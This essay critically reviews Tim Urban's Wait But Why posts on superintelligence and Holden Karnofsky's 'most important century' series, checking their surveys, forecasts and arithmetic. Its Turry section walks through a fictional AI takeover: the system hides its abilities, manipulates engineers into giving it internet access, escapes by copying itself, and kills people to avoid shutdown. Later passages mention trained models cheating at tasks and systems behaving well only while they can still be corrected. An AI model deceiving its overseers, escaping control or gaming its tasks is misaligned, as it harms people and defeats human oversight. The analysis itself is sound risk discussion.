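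Urban's last step is to argue that because humans dominate the Earth by being cleverer than other animals, a superintelligence would dominate humans. If our "meagre brains" could invent wifi, he writes, something vastly smarter should have no trouble controlling the position of every atom in the world. The argument about dominance is strong, as a chimpanzee's survival now depends largely on what people decide. But in the claim about atoms, Urban ignores the limits of energy, materials and time, which intelligence can work around but not remove. That claim is also hard to reconcile with his insistence at the start of part two that "there is no way to know what ASI will do".

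A superintelligence could cure ageing and disease or immediately end all life, and part one closes by asking, "Will it be a nice God?" Readers who doubted the 170,000 or ninety-minute figures could still find the question fair, because it applies to any machine much more capable than people, however long that takes to build. Whether such a machine would be good for us depends on its goals, which part one barely discusses.

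## Wait But Why on expert surveys and the danger of a badly chosen goal

Urban builds part two around the image of a balance beam. Every species walks along it for a while and then falls off into extinction, as 99.9 per cent have so far. Bostrom calls extinction an *attractor state*, one that species tend towards and never leave. He thinks a species could also fall off the other side, into immortality, which would be just as permanent because a species that had conquered ageing, disease and accident would be safe for good. No species on Earth has yet been clever enough to do so. Urban expects superintelligence to have such large effects that it would probably knock humanity off one side or the other.

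Urban calls the arrival of superintelligence the tripwire, and organises the rest of the post around when people will hit it and which side of the beam they will land on. The image conveys the stakes in a few lines to someone who has never heard of Bostrom. But it leaves out the possibility of a large but survivable change, like the spread of electricity, and the experts Urban later cites gave such outcomes a probability of more than half.

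### The survey and the year 2060

Urban first describes the disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive. Kurzweil and the computer scientist Ben Goertzel expect it within decades. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the psychologist Gary Marcus think that people like them badly underestimate the difficulty. Bostrom thinks neither side has grounds for certainty, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that superintelligence would ever come. Urban then uses a survey to find the centre of opinion.

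For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Urban writes that they asked hundreds of AI experts at a series of conferences. They invited 549 people, but only 170 (31 per cent) replied, and only two of the groups were drawn from conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those meetings, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and one on AGI. The other two groups were members of a Greek professional association and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

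Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire used the term "high-level machine intelligence" because they thought "AGI" would put some people off. They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and asked by what years respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it existing. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They then asked how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years and within thirty, and the median answers were 10 and 75 per cent.

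| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human-level AI | 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of it | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
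| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 18% |

The figures in the last column are means and the others are medians. The AGI conference-goers supplied 42 per cent of replies and were the most confident that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI. Muehlhauser advised using the most-cited authors' answers instead. Their median year for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, though he added that ten years was not a big difference. The gap is wider on whether superintelligence would follow within thirty years, which the most-cited authors gave a 50 per cent chance and the conference-goers 90 per cent.

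People who think the idea is confused may also have ignored the email. Dreyfus openly refused, telling the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question. An earlier poll shows how much results can depend on who is asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 per cent of voters said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said that they never would.

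The medians also exclude anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50 per cent date and 28, about one respondent in six, for the 90 per cent date. Urban tells teenage readers that the median expert is almost certain AGI will arrive in their lifetime, but that median covers only the respondents who named a year.

Urban supports the survey with another, which James Barrat conducted at Goertzel's annual AGI conference. Of Barrat's respondents, 42 per cent expected AGI by 2030, another 25 per cent by 2050, and only 2 per cent never. Urban calls the results "pretty similar" and treats this as confirmation. But the agreement adds little, because Müller and Bostrom's largest group also consisted of people who had attended a conference about AGI.

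Urban wants a date for superintelligence, but no one had asked the experts for one, so he guesses that the median expert would have given a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within twenty years of AGI. This is a reasonable interpolation, since a straight line between 10 per cent at two years and 75 per cent at thirty crosses 50 per cent at about nineteen. He adds the twenty years to 2040 and reports 2060 as the view "right in the center of the world of AI experts".

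Medians cannot be added in this way. Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2030 and superintelligence 40 years later, a second says 2040 and 5 years, and a third says 2080 and 20 years. The median date for AGI is 2040 and the median gap is 20 years, so Urban's method gives 2060. But the experts expect superintelligence in 2070, 2045 and 2100, so their median is 2070, and none of them holds the view Urban would attribute to the group. With other answers, his method could give a date that is too late instead of too early. The direction of the error depends on whether the people who expect AGI late also expect a long gap, which readers cannot tell from the published medians.

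Even without that problem, 2060 depends heavily on the choice of group. The same calculation for the most-cited authors gives 2080, and it needs no guess because their median chance was exactly 50 per cent at thirty years. Urban admits that all these statistics are speculative, but he then calls 2060 "a very reasonable estimate" and later writes that the median expert "put that moment at 2060", which presents his own guess as the expert's answer. Forecasters have revised their dates many times since, and the 2040 median date has not yet arrived.

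Müller and Bostrom also asked whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad. Urban reports a 52 per cent chance of a good or extremely good outcome, 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad, and 17 per cent for neutral. He infers that the experts are "pretty sure this will be a huge deal". But these totals combine mild answers with extreme ones. Respondents gave 24 per cent to "extremely good" and 18 per cent to "extremely bad", leaving 58 per cent for the three outcomes in between. On that evidence, the experts thought humanity more likely than not to avoid both extremes. Urban could fairly reply, as he partly does, that the question was about human-level machines and that answers about superintelligence would be more extreme.

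His next claim isn't based on a survey. He draws a chart with experts' predicted dates on one axis and their optimism on the other, labels most of it the Main Camp, and states that over three quarters of the experts fall into two smaller camps inside it, Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue. He doesn't list the experts or explain how he counted them. He had read dozens of opinions, mostly from people who had chosen to write about superintelligence, so the fraction may describe his reading list well enough, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, most of whom had published no opinion on the subject.

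### Confident Corner and Kurzweil's record

Urban presents the optimists' case first and asks readers to set aside their scepticism for a while. He borrows three possible roles for a superintelligence from Bostrom. An *oracle* answers questions, such as how to build a more efficient car engine. A *genie* carries out a command, such as building that engine, and then waits for the next command. A *sovereign* receives a broad aim, such as finding people a better way to travel than by car, and decides for itself how to pursue it. Urban then presents Kurzweil's account of what such machines could do, from removing carbon dioxide from the air to turning garbage into meat.

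The greatest promise is an end to ageing. Urban compares a body to a car, which would run forever if somebody perfectly replaced each part as it wore out. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that nothing yet found in biology makes death inevitable. Both points count against the belief that ageing is a law of nature, but they don't show how hard the repairs would be. Urban assumes that a superintelligence could make them by rearranging atoms at will, a claim he had made in part one without much support.

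Urban was surprised that Kurzweil's critics didn't call all this impossible. They said it could happen if people made superintelligence safely, and Bostrom himself wrote that such a machine could eliminate disease and let people live indefinitely. Muehlhauser pointed out that Bostrom, like Kurzweil, is a famous futurist. Muehlhauser agreed with both men about the possible benefits, but suspected that most AI scientists would say such things obviously can't happen. Urban had found agreement among critics who already shared Kurzweil's basic assumptions.

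Urban admits that Kurzweil "sounds fully like a crackpot" but offers his biography as a reason to listen to him. Kurzweil invented the flatbed scanner and an early reading machine for the blind, wrote five bestsellers, and had "a pretty good record" of correct predictions. For the last point, Urban links to an article that put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86 per cent, a figure Kurzweil had calculated himself.

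Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and judged 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", a total of 127, or 86 per cent. He rated 17 as partly correct and only three as wrong. "Essentially correct" covered predictions that he thought would come true within a few years, because he had meant them for a decade and not a particular year. He also interpreted his predictions generously. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as true because people clipped iPods to their blouses and wore hearing aids with chips inside. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, an earlier self-assessment divided the book into 108 predictions, of which he passed 102.

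The researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had nine volunteers rate 172 separate statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 per cent as true or weakly true and 46 per cent as false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group of volunteers was harsher, rating 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. The score also depends on how the markers divided the text. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, but wondered whether the second deserved any credit.

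Armstrong still thought Kurzweil had done much better than chance, and called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". Muehlhauser guessed that the record was impressive, though less so than Kurzweil believed, and noted that nobody else had written down as many specific forecasts for comparison. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse. About half of the ratings from 34 volunteers were plain "false", and only about a quarter were true or weakly true. These results remove the main reason Urban gave for trusting Kurzweil, especially on biology and nanotechnology, which are far outside his field, but they don't refute his forecast of AGI by 2029.

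Urban also makes Kurzweil sound more carefree than he was. He quotes Kurzweil's answer to the dangers, that superintelligence "will reflect our values because it will be us", and calls it a brush-off. Yet Kurzweil (2006) described unfriendly AI as the most daunting challenge, because people could do little against a more intelligent system intent on destroying them. He recommended spreading good values through society and admitted that this was not foolproof. His view of the danger was close to that of the thinkers on Anxious Avenue, and he differed mainly in hoping that people and machines would merge before it became serious.

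### Gray goo

Midway through the hopeful half, Urban puts a frightening digression about nanotechnology in a coloured box. Nanotechnology means building things at the scale of molecules. Early theorists imagined trillions of tiny robots doing the work, which could be produced by making one robot that copies itself. If the copying never stopped, the robots might eat every living thing for its carbon and leave only a mass of robots, known as "gray goo".

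Urban calculates that this would end life in three and a half hours. He estimates that living things contain 10<sup>45</sup> carbon atoms and one robot contains 10<sup>6</sup>, so 10<sup>39</sup> robots would use all the carbon. One robot becomes that many after about 130 doublings, at 100 seconds each. His steps follow correctly from one another and are more consistent than those in Kurzweil's *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), which starts from the same two numbers but arrives at only 10<sup>34</sup> robots, a hundred thousand times too few.

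The replication time of 100 seconds comes from Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, a study of whether robots could eat the biosphere. Freitas put the carbon in living things at 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, or about 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> atoms, which makes Urban's figure nearly 20,000 times too high. Correcting it removes only about 14 doublings, or 24 minutes, so the error barely affects the answer.

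The sum does depend on a much less careful assumption, that each new robot finds fresh food beside it. Robots in the middle of a growing mass would have nothing left to eat but one another. They would have to travel to reach the rest of the world's carbon, and tiny machines travel slowly. Freitas assumed that they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres per second, and found that they would need around 30 days to spread from one place to the whole Earth. They would also give off heat, and would have to take some 20 months to avoid warming the planet by more than about 4°C. A faster outbreak would be easier to detect. Urban leaves out the caveat Kurzweil gave directly after his sum, that the robots would have to travel and the destruction would probably take weeks to circle the globe.

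He then describes a terrorist who makes a few trillion robots, lets them spread unnoticed for some weeks, and has them destroy all life in 90 minutes. In Kurzweil's version, the robots multiply secretly as they spread, until they have used one carbon atom in every thousand trillion. The remaining 50 or so doublings do take around 90 minutes. Starting from a few trillion, the robots would need nearly 90 doublings, which would take almost two and a half hours. The extra hour wouldn't change the outcome, but the precise figure makes the story seem more authoritative than it is.

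Drexler objected to more than the arithmetic. He had coined the term "gray goo", and in a 1986 book that Freitas quotes, he warned that tough artificial bacteria could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". In the email that Urban pasted into the post, he wrote that people love scare stories and that "this one belongs with the zombies". He was joking and gave no reasons, but by then designers of molecular manufacturing preferred large fixed systems, more like factories, which don't need robots that feed and breed in the wild. Kurzweil agreed that this would probably prevent accidents, and worried instead about people who built such robots on purpose. Freitas also thought that such robots were very unlikely to arise by accident.

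Urban added the email without changing his calculation, and the correction appears only in the box. Self-copying nanobots reappear later in the same post, where a machine uses them to kill everyone.

### Anxious Avenue and the story of Turry

Urban introduces the people worried about AI with Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing marbles from an urn. White marbles are harmless or useful inventions, red ones are dangerous, and a black one would destroy humanity. Urban says readers can tell that nobody has drawn a black marble yet because they are alive. This record is less reassuring than it looks, since nobody would be around to notice a different one. Bostrom considers superintelligence the strongest candidate yet for a black marble.

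Urban next sets aside the evil robot and the tyrant with an obedient machine, whom he compares to Jafar seizing the genie in *Aladdin*. The experts he read thought a bad owner would lose control of a superintelligence just as a good one would. He then uses a story to explain what they are afraid of.

Robotica, a company of 15 people, is building Turry, an AI system with a mechanical arm that writes advertising cards by hand. It practises one sentence, "We love our customers", and compares photographs of its work with samples of real handwriting. It improves quickly and finds ways to improve faster. When the engineers ask what else it needs, it requests more examples of casual English, which are easiest to get from the internet. Company rules forbid connecting it, but the engineers fear their competitors and know that Turry is far less intelligent than a person, so they connect it for an hour.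 A month later everyone in the office starts coughing, and by the end of the day humans are extinct. Turry goes on writing cards until paper covers the Earth, then sends out probes to continue on other planets.

Only afterwards does Urban go back through the events and explain them, mostly in Bostrom's terms.

| What the reader first sees | What Urban says was happening | The concept |
|---|---|---|
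| Turry gets better at getting better | Its intelligence rises far beyond the human level | Fast takeoff, driven by *intelligence amplification* |
| It chats with the engineers and seems simple | It hides its abilities so that nobody takes precautions | *Covert preparation* |
| It asks for casual English | It has predicted that they will offer the internet | *Social manipulation* |
| The engineers connect it for an hour | It copies itself to other computers and tricks strangers into building nanobots | *Escape* |
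| Everyone dies | Nanobots placed all over the world release poison gas together | *Strike* |
| Paper covers the Earth | It no longer needs to hide and pursues the goal it always had | *Overt operation*, with an unchanged final goal |

Urban tells the story before explaining it, so readers at first know only what the engineers know. The request for casual English sounds like a sensible way to improve an advertising product, and many readers would have plugged in the cable. When they learn what the request was for, they realize they missed the danger too, which is more memorable than a warning that clever machines might deceive people. If Urban had explained covert preparation first, readers would have suspected Turry from the start. The shock also leaves them with questions, such as why nobody switched the machine off, which Urban lists before answering.

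This makes the story a good way to teach the argument but a poor way to test it. The reader misses the clue because Urban chose what to show, and Turry's plan works because he says it does. Urban doesn't show several of the most doubtful steps, including the takeoff itself, the month in which thousands of plans go "without a hitch", and the construction of nanobots from ordered strands of DNA. He justifies them by saying that a superintelligence would find ways people cannot imagine, which might be true but could be used to defend any plot.

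In the story, all AI companies keep self-learning systems off the internet as a safety measure, so Turry has to ask for access. This did not become standard practice. Developers now train their leading models on text from the web and sell them with tools for browsing it.

### Whether makers program an AI system's goals

Urban explains the catastrophe by the AI system's goal, since "its motivation is whatever we programmed its motivation to be". Turry's makers gave it the goal of writing and testing as many notes as possible, as quickly as possible, and it kept that goal as it became more intelligent. It killed people because they could switch it off or rewrite its code, either of which would mean fewer notes, and because their bodies contained useful atoms. It did not hate them, just as a person getting a haircut does not hate the hair.

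Muehlhauser objected to the premise because most AI programs of the time had no goals. As far as he could tell, Siri followed a long list of rules for responding to different commands rather than trying to be useful to its owner. Only some of its components had goals, such as the one that guessed which words a person had spoken. He expected goals to become more important as systems became more independent. Nobody can list every combination of wind and route that a Predator drone might meet, so its operator gives it a destination and the drone works out how to get there.

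Later methods depart from Urban's premise in another way. Developers of large language models do not write a final goal into the code. They first train a network to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. They then have it produce answers, and adjust it to make the answers that people or automatic checks rate highly more likely. Developers can write down the behaviour they want and train towards it, but the result is billions of numbers that produced well-rated answers in training, and developers cannot simply read from these what the system would pursue in a new situation.

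Turry's design illustrates the difference. Urban gives it a programmed goal, but also has it learn from ratings of GOOD or BAD on each note. Learning from ratings is much closer to how developers now train AI. Trained that way, Turry might learn to aim at good handwriting, at resembling the stored samples, or at getting a GOOD rating by any available means, including holding an old photograph in front of the camera. All three goals would lead to the same ratings in the early weeks, so the engineers couldn't tell from the ratings which one Turry had learned.

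Some of Urban's argument fails without the premise. He warns that a machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains, that one told to make them smile might paralyse their faces, and that one told to end hunger might kill everybody. In each case the machine does what its makers wrote and ignores what they plainly meant. Current language models usually interpret a request much as a person would, because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing. Urban's claim that a superintelligent Siri would value human life no more than a calculator does is also hasty, since training can shape how a system treats people. But a system that understands what people want may still not act on it, so good interpretation does not remove the danger.

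Urban also presents the task as a search for the right sentence. He prefers Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which would have the machine do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He likes that it would let morality keep developing, whereas a fixed moral code might bind people a thousand years from now to today's ideas. But even a perfect sentence would be of little use to developers without a reliable way to make a system pursue it.

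Other parts do not depend on where the goal came from. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals a mind could have, whether somebody typed them in or training produced them by accident. Nearly any long-term goal gives a system reasons to keep running and acquire resources. A system with the wrong aims would also have a reason to behave well while its makers could still correct it. These points may be even more worrying if nobody typed the goal in, because Robotica at least knew what it had asked for, while real developers can end up with an aim that nobody chose. Researchers have since caught trained models cheating at tasks in ways their makers never intended.

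The argument that remains is conditional. If a system is far more capable than people, consistently pursues some aim, and that aim leaves out something people need, then people are in serious danger. Urban claims more when he writes that almost any AI will "default to Unfriendly AI" unless its makers code it carefully. To support that claim, he would have to show that such systems tend to pursue fixed, far-reaching aims, but he only assumes it. Developers could instead build a system that finishes a task and stops, or one that has no strong aim beyond the current request. Turry's story cannot show whether such systems would stay that way as they became more capable.

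Muehlhauser was more pessimistic than Urban about correcting mistakes late. Urban imagined developers who give an early system a crude goal and plan to revise it afterwards. Muehlhauser suspected that most designs could not be made safe with any goal. He compared the task to giving a security expert three years to make Microsoft Windows unhackable. The expert would fail because the designers of Windows had wanted it to be cheap and convenient, and an unhackable system would have to be built for security from the beginning. In 2017 he added a note that this view was contentious and that some people who had thought about the problem for longer were more hopeful.

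### The race and Urban's mixed feelings

Urban argues that developers will be too rushed to take such care, because many governments and companies want to be first and the first to succeed may win everything. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to suppress all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*, and he calls the resulting single power a *singleton*. A friendly singleton could prevent anyone from building a dangerous competitor, but an unfriendly one would rule for good, so Urban concludes that people have only one chance.

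The argument depends on a fast takeoff. A few days' lead is decisive if a machine multiplies its abilities in hours, but not if the process takes twenty years. Urban himself used a twenty-year gap to reach 2060, and he doesn't mention the conflict. He also feared that a secret project could make the breakthrough unnoticed, because good AI research needed little money. Muehlhauser replied that one could at least track the 500 or so most talented researchers, and that colleagues would notice if Geoffrey Hinton or Ilya Sutskever disappeared. The strongest systems have since come from a few well-known companies with very expensive data centres. These companies race one another, as Urban expected, but their projects are hard to hide.

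He ends by admitting that he had been going back and forth for a month. When he thinks about humanity, he wants everyone to slow down and be incredibly careful, however long it takes. But then he thinks about not dying, and begins to suspect that human art is not that good, that many people have annoying laughs, and that it would be a "massive bummer" if somebody cured death just after he died.

The joke reflects a real disagreement about how much harm caution would do. About 60 million people die each year, out of some eight billion. If superintelligence would have saved them all, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives, on average, as raising the risk that it kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points. A person who cared only about those now alive should accept the delay if it reduced the risk by more than that. Someone who also counted all the generations that might follow should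 accept it for a far smaller reduction. Someone who doubted that superintelligence would end ageing would expect the delay to lose many fewer lives. Urban gives no such figures and does not choose between his two moods, but he asks his readers to start talking about the subject.

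## The Cold Takes claim that this could be the most important century

Urban wanted to convince readers that a machine could become more capable than its makers and that people might not survive it. Karnofsky, writing in 2021, began with the claim that people alive today live at an extraordinary time in history. On his roadmap, he doesn't say what kind of AI he has in mind until the fifth post. The earlier posts discuss the galaxy, copied minds and economic growth, and they make the later ones sound less strange.

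### How the series fits together

The summary page on Cold Takes reduces the argument to five claims. Enough progress in technology could lead to a long-lasting civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. This could happen much sooner than most people think, because AI might set off an explosion in productivity. AI capable of doing so will probably exist by 2100. The story sounds too wild to take seriously, but there are reasons to think we already live in a wild time. The last claim is that we are not ready for this. Some of these claims get a single post, while the forecast of when the AI will arrive gets four.

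Karnofsky published the roadmap before the later posts, so readers could see where the argument was heading. He also repeated one diagram near the top of the posts. It shows today's world leading to transformative AI, then to a world run by misaligned AI, by *digital people* (his name for conscious persons made of software) or by something else. The last stage is a stable civilisation across the galaxy. He said in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* that he used the diagram "over and over again" to make the series easy to follow.

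María Gutiérrez Rojas and Ludwig Schubert drew many of the charts. The series also includes an animation of the view from a plane speeding down a runway, which Karnofsky uses as a metaphor for the world economy. The passengers debate how to make their seatbelts comfortable and who is to blame for the noise, but nobody asks what happens when the runway ends.

The series closes with *Call to vigilance* (Karnofsky, 2021), dated 14 September 2021. Karnofsky explains that writers who describe a neglected problem usually end with a call to action, but that nobody knows which actions would help with this one and which would do harm. He asks convinced readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on, but to take whatever steps look good on any view and put themselves in a position to do more later. He says the right response to a possible billion-dollar company is "Woohoo", but admits that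 his own response to the most important century is closer to wanting to vomit.

### Two meanings and a range of 15 to 30 per cent

In Cold Takes' *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky gives the phrase two meanings. One is that this is the most important century for humanity, because it is when humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. Digital people or AI systems with their own aims might take over that role. Either could multiply and work too fast for ordinary humans to follow, so whoever sets up the first ones may have the last good chance to influence what comes next. Other species could have had their own most important century, and he suggests that for chimpanzees it may have been one in which humans began to emerge.

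The more ambitious meaning is that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy. For that to be true, whatever replaces us would also have to keep its values fixed for billions of years, which Karnofsky calls *lock-in*.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives his odds as a series of linked estimates, starting with PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), his name for AI that can do the work of human researchers.

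| Step | Chance, if the steps above it happen | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Something like PASTA exists by 2100 | about 2/3 | about 67% |
| Soon afterwards, humans are no longer the main force in world events | at least 1/2 | at least 33% |
| Whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy | at least 1/2 | at least 17% |

He then sums this up as a "15-30% chance" that the title of the series is true "in one sense or another". The range combines his estimates for two claims, roughly 30 per cent for the one about humanity and 15 per cent for the one about the galaxy, both rounded down slightly from his own minimums. New readers of the collected edition don't learn how confident Karnofsky is until about a hundred pages in, where the range appears in an objection he raises against himself.

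He adds that many beings could say something similar. The first bacteria could have said they were living in the most important five billion years, and a digital person in 2080 might say the same of their decade. He thinks they could all be right, which is possible because the shorter period lies inside the longer one. But to be the most important century, this one has to matter more than every other century, including all those still to come.

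### Why Karnofsky calls every view wild

Karnofsky begins his case for a special era by observing that people will probably be able to spread through the galaxy one day and that nothing else seems to have done so yet. *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* describes how spacecraft could mine other planets, build robots and computers there, and power settlements with light from nearby stars. He estimates that this expansion would take about 1.4 billion years at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, and he expects the real figure to be far lower. The universe is nearly 14 billion years old. If the expansion happens, the people alive today are among the first of a vast number of people, at the very start of a short period in which the galaxy goes from almost lifeless to populated.

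Karnofsky writes that readers will think he is more likely to have delusions of grandeur than to be right that this could be the most important century, and that the same thought kept him sceptical for years. He replies that the alternatives are just as odd.

Someone might agree that the expansion will happen but expect it to take much longer. AI might need many more breakthroughs, putting the expansion 500 years away, or civilisations might rise and fall for 100,000 years first. Neither delay would fill a single pixel on Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy. If a chart of 15 billion years is 1,500 pixels wide, each pixel covers ten million years, so a delay of 100,000 years moves the event by a hundredth of a pixel.

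Karnofsky considers why humanity might never spread through the galaxy. Settling other planets may be impossible, people may not want to do it, or settlements may not last. Humanity may destroy itself, though if it did so through misaligned AI, the AI could spread through the galaxy instead. Aliens may get there first. They may even be here already, in which case they are hiding and leaving the energy of all the visible stars unused. He puts the combined chance of such outcomes above 50 per cent, but would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely, since that would require great confidence about the limits of technology or the choices of everyone who will ever live.

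Karnofsky thinks a galaxy-wide civilisation will probably never exist. In the post, he argues only against people who are nearly certain it never will, and his argument against them is good.

In an ordinary situation, he writes, we might have found ourselves in a crowded galaxy with a long recorded history of settlement, or in a world where space travel and computers were plainly impossible. Instead the galaxy looks empty and expansion looks feasible. People usually discuss this tension as the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no aliens despite the many stars they could come from. Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would mean our species has already got past the hardest steps. Signs of intelligence elsewhere would change his mind, because whatever had stopped those beings from spreading would probably stop us too.

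But even if every step is right, the argument establishes only a special era of perhaps a thousand centuries, and the post gives no reason to favour this century over the others. Karnofsky says that the slower view and his own are the same "in the scheme of things", which is true on a galactic timescale, but they are completely different for someone deciding what to do with the next thirty years. He concedes that the slower view lacks the same urgency for our generation, and his closing lines refer to choices made "in the next 100,000 years - or even this century".

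### Growth that cannot last

Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* plots world economic output on two charts. The first begins in 1950 and shows output rising in a straight line, which makes growth of a few per cent a year look normal. The second begins in 5000 BC, and its line stays almost flat for most of its length before turning nearly vertical. Karnofsky calls the outlook that goes with the first chart "Business As Usual" and complains that almost all news and analysis takes it for granted.

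Then he works out how long the steep part could continue. At 2 per cent a year the economy doubles about every 35 years, and over 8,200 years it grows by a factor of

1.02<sup>8,200</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>70</sup>.

For the number of atoms in the galaxy, he takes the highest estimate he found of its mass, 4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> times that of the Sun, and divides it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind:

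(4.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kg) ÷ (1.67 × 10<sup>-27</sup> kg) ≈ 5.4 × 10<sup>69</sup>.

Each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. Both calculations are correct, and their assumptions are generous. Astronomers think most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which contains no atoms, and even at the speed of light, nobody could get a third of the way to the galaxy's centre in 8,200 years. Correcting for this changes the date very little, because at 2 per cent annual growth the economy becomes ten times larger in about 116 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes an earlier version of the argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumed the economy doubles every fifteen years and found it would grow by a factor of 10<sup>200</sup> in ten thousand years.

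Some readers objected that economic value could keep growing without using more material, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky accepted that this was conceivable and worked out what it would take. He imagined that the best second of a person's life was worth as much as the whole world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach this total in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later everyone's year would have to be some 20 billion times better still. His calculation gives a year ten times too many seconds, but at that growth rate the error changes the timing by only about 116 years.

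He said the argument was "never meant to be a mathematical proof", and it isn't one, since nobody knows the upper limit on how much a person could value an experience. But it does make thousands of years of steady growth very hard to believe in.

Growth at the present rate will therefore end within the next ten thousand years or so. The calculation does not show how it will end, or that it will end in this century rather than in the fiftieth from now. Karnofsky suggests that growth might fade away, be cut short by a catastrophe, or speed up until it reached the limits of what is possible. An economy that doubled every year could keep going for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. He thinks a speed-up is more likely than a slow fade, because growth accelerated over most of recorded history. As further evidence that change has been concentrated near the present,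 he notes that 553 of the 654 pages in Isaac Asimov's chronology of science and discovery cover the years after 1500, though the book starts in 4 million BC. He admits that such books may favour recent events.

More recently, growth has slowed. One reader pointed out to Karnofsky that the world economy grew by around 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s but only about 3 per cent three doublings later. Earlier in history, three doublings had generally brought faster growth, so the peak might already have passed. Karnofsky agreed that this was important, and replied that economic trends alone would lead him to give an explosion of growth this century a chance of perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. The rest of his confidence comes from his forecasts about AI and his separate argument that the results of automated research would speed up further research.

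### How unlikely is any one century?

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had already argued against this kind of claim. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) responds to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill lists Karnofsky among the people who most influenced the paper.

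MacAskill calls a time *influential* if a person can expect to do a lot of good by spending a given amount of money or effort directly, without investing it for later. He then tests the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that one day spreads to the stars. He argues that before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random member of the whole population, past and future. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

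Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, as MacAskill illustrates with a shuffled pack of cards. Any particular order is extremely unlikely, but you believe the one in front of you because you can see it. If the cards come out in perfect sequence, however, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. He thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is similarly "fishy", because bad reasoning could also explain why someone believes it. People notice the events of their own time more than others, and those who want action on a danger are tempted to overrate it. In ancient China, for example, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to seize "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

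MacAskill also estimates how strong the evidence would need to be. Even if far fewer people are still to come, and the starting chance is 1 in 100 million, raising it to 1 in 10 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million. A well-run medical trial with a just-significant result multiplies the odds by about three. The arguments for the hinge of history are informal, and he doesn't see how they could be millions of times stronger evidence than such a trial.

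Karnofsky says the objection is close to his biggest past source of doubt. He applies it to centuries instead of people, then tries to raise the starting probability before bringing in any evidence about AI.

| Assumption | Chance that this century is the one |
|---|---|
| Civilisation lasts billions of years and every century is equally likely | less than 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Humanity's future is about as long as its past | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
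| A galaxy-wide civilisation begins at some point in the next 1,000 centuries | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | 15 to 30 in 100 |

The third row accounts for how early we are. If there is a single launch and it comes within the next 100,000 years, later centuries are no longer candidates. Karnofsky admits that the resulting probability is still about 100 times lower than his estimate. If the launch had to happen while growth was still as fast as today's, the limit on growth would leave only about 82 candidate centuries and raise this one's chance to roughly 1 in 80. His estimate is still 12 to 24 times higher than that, and only evidence about AI itself could justify the difference.

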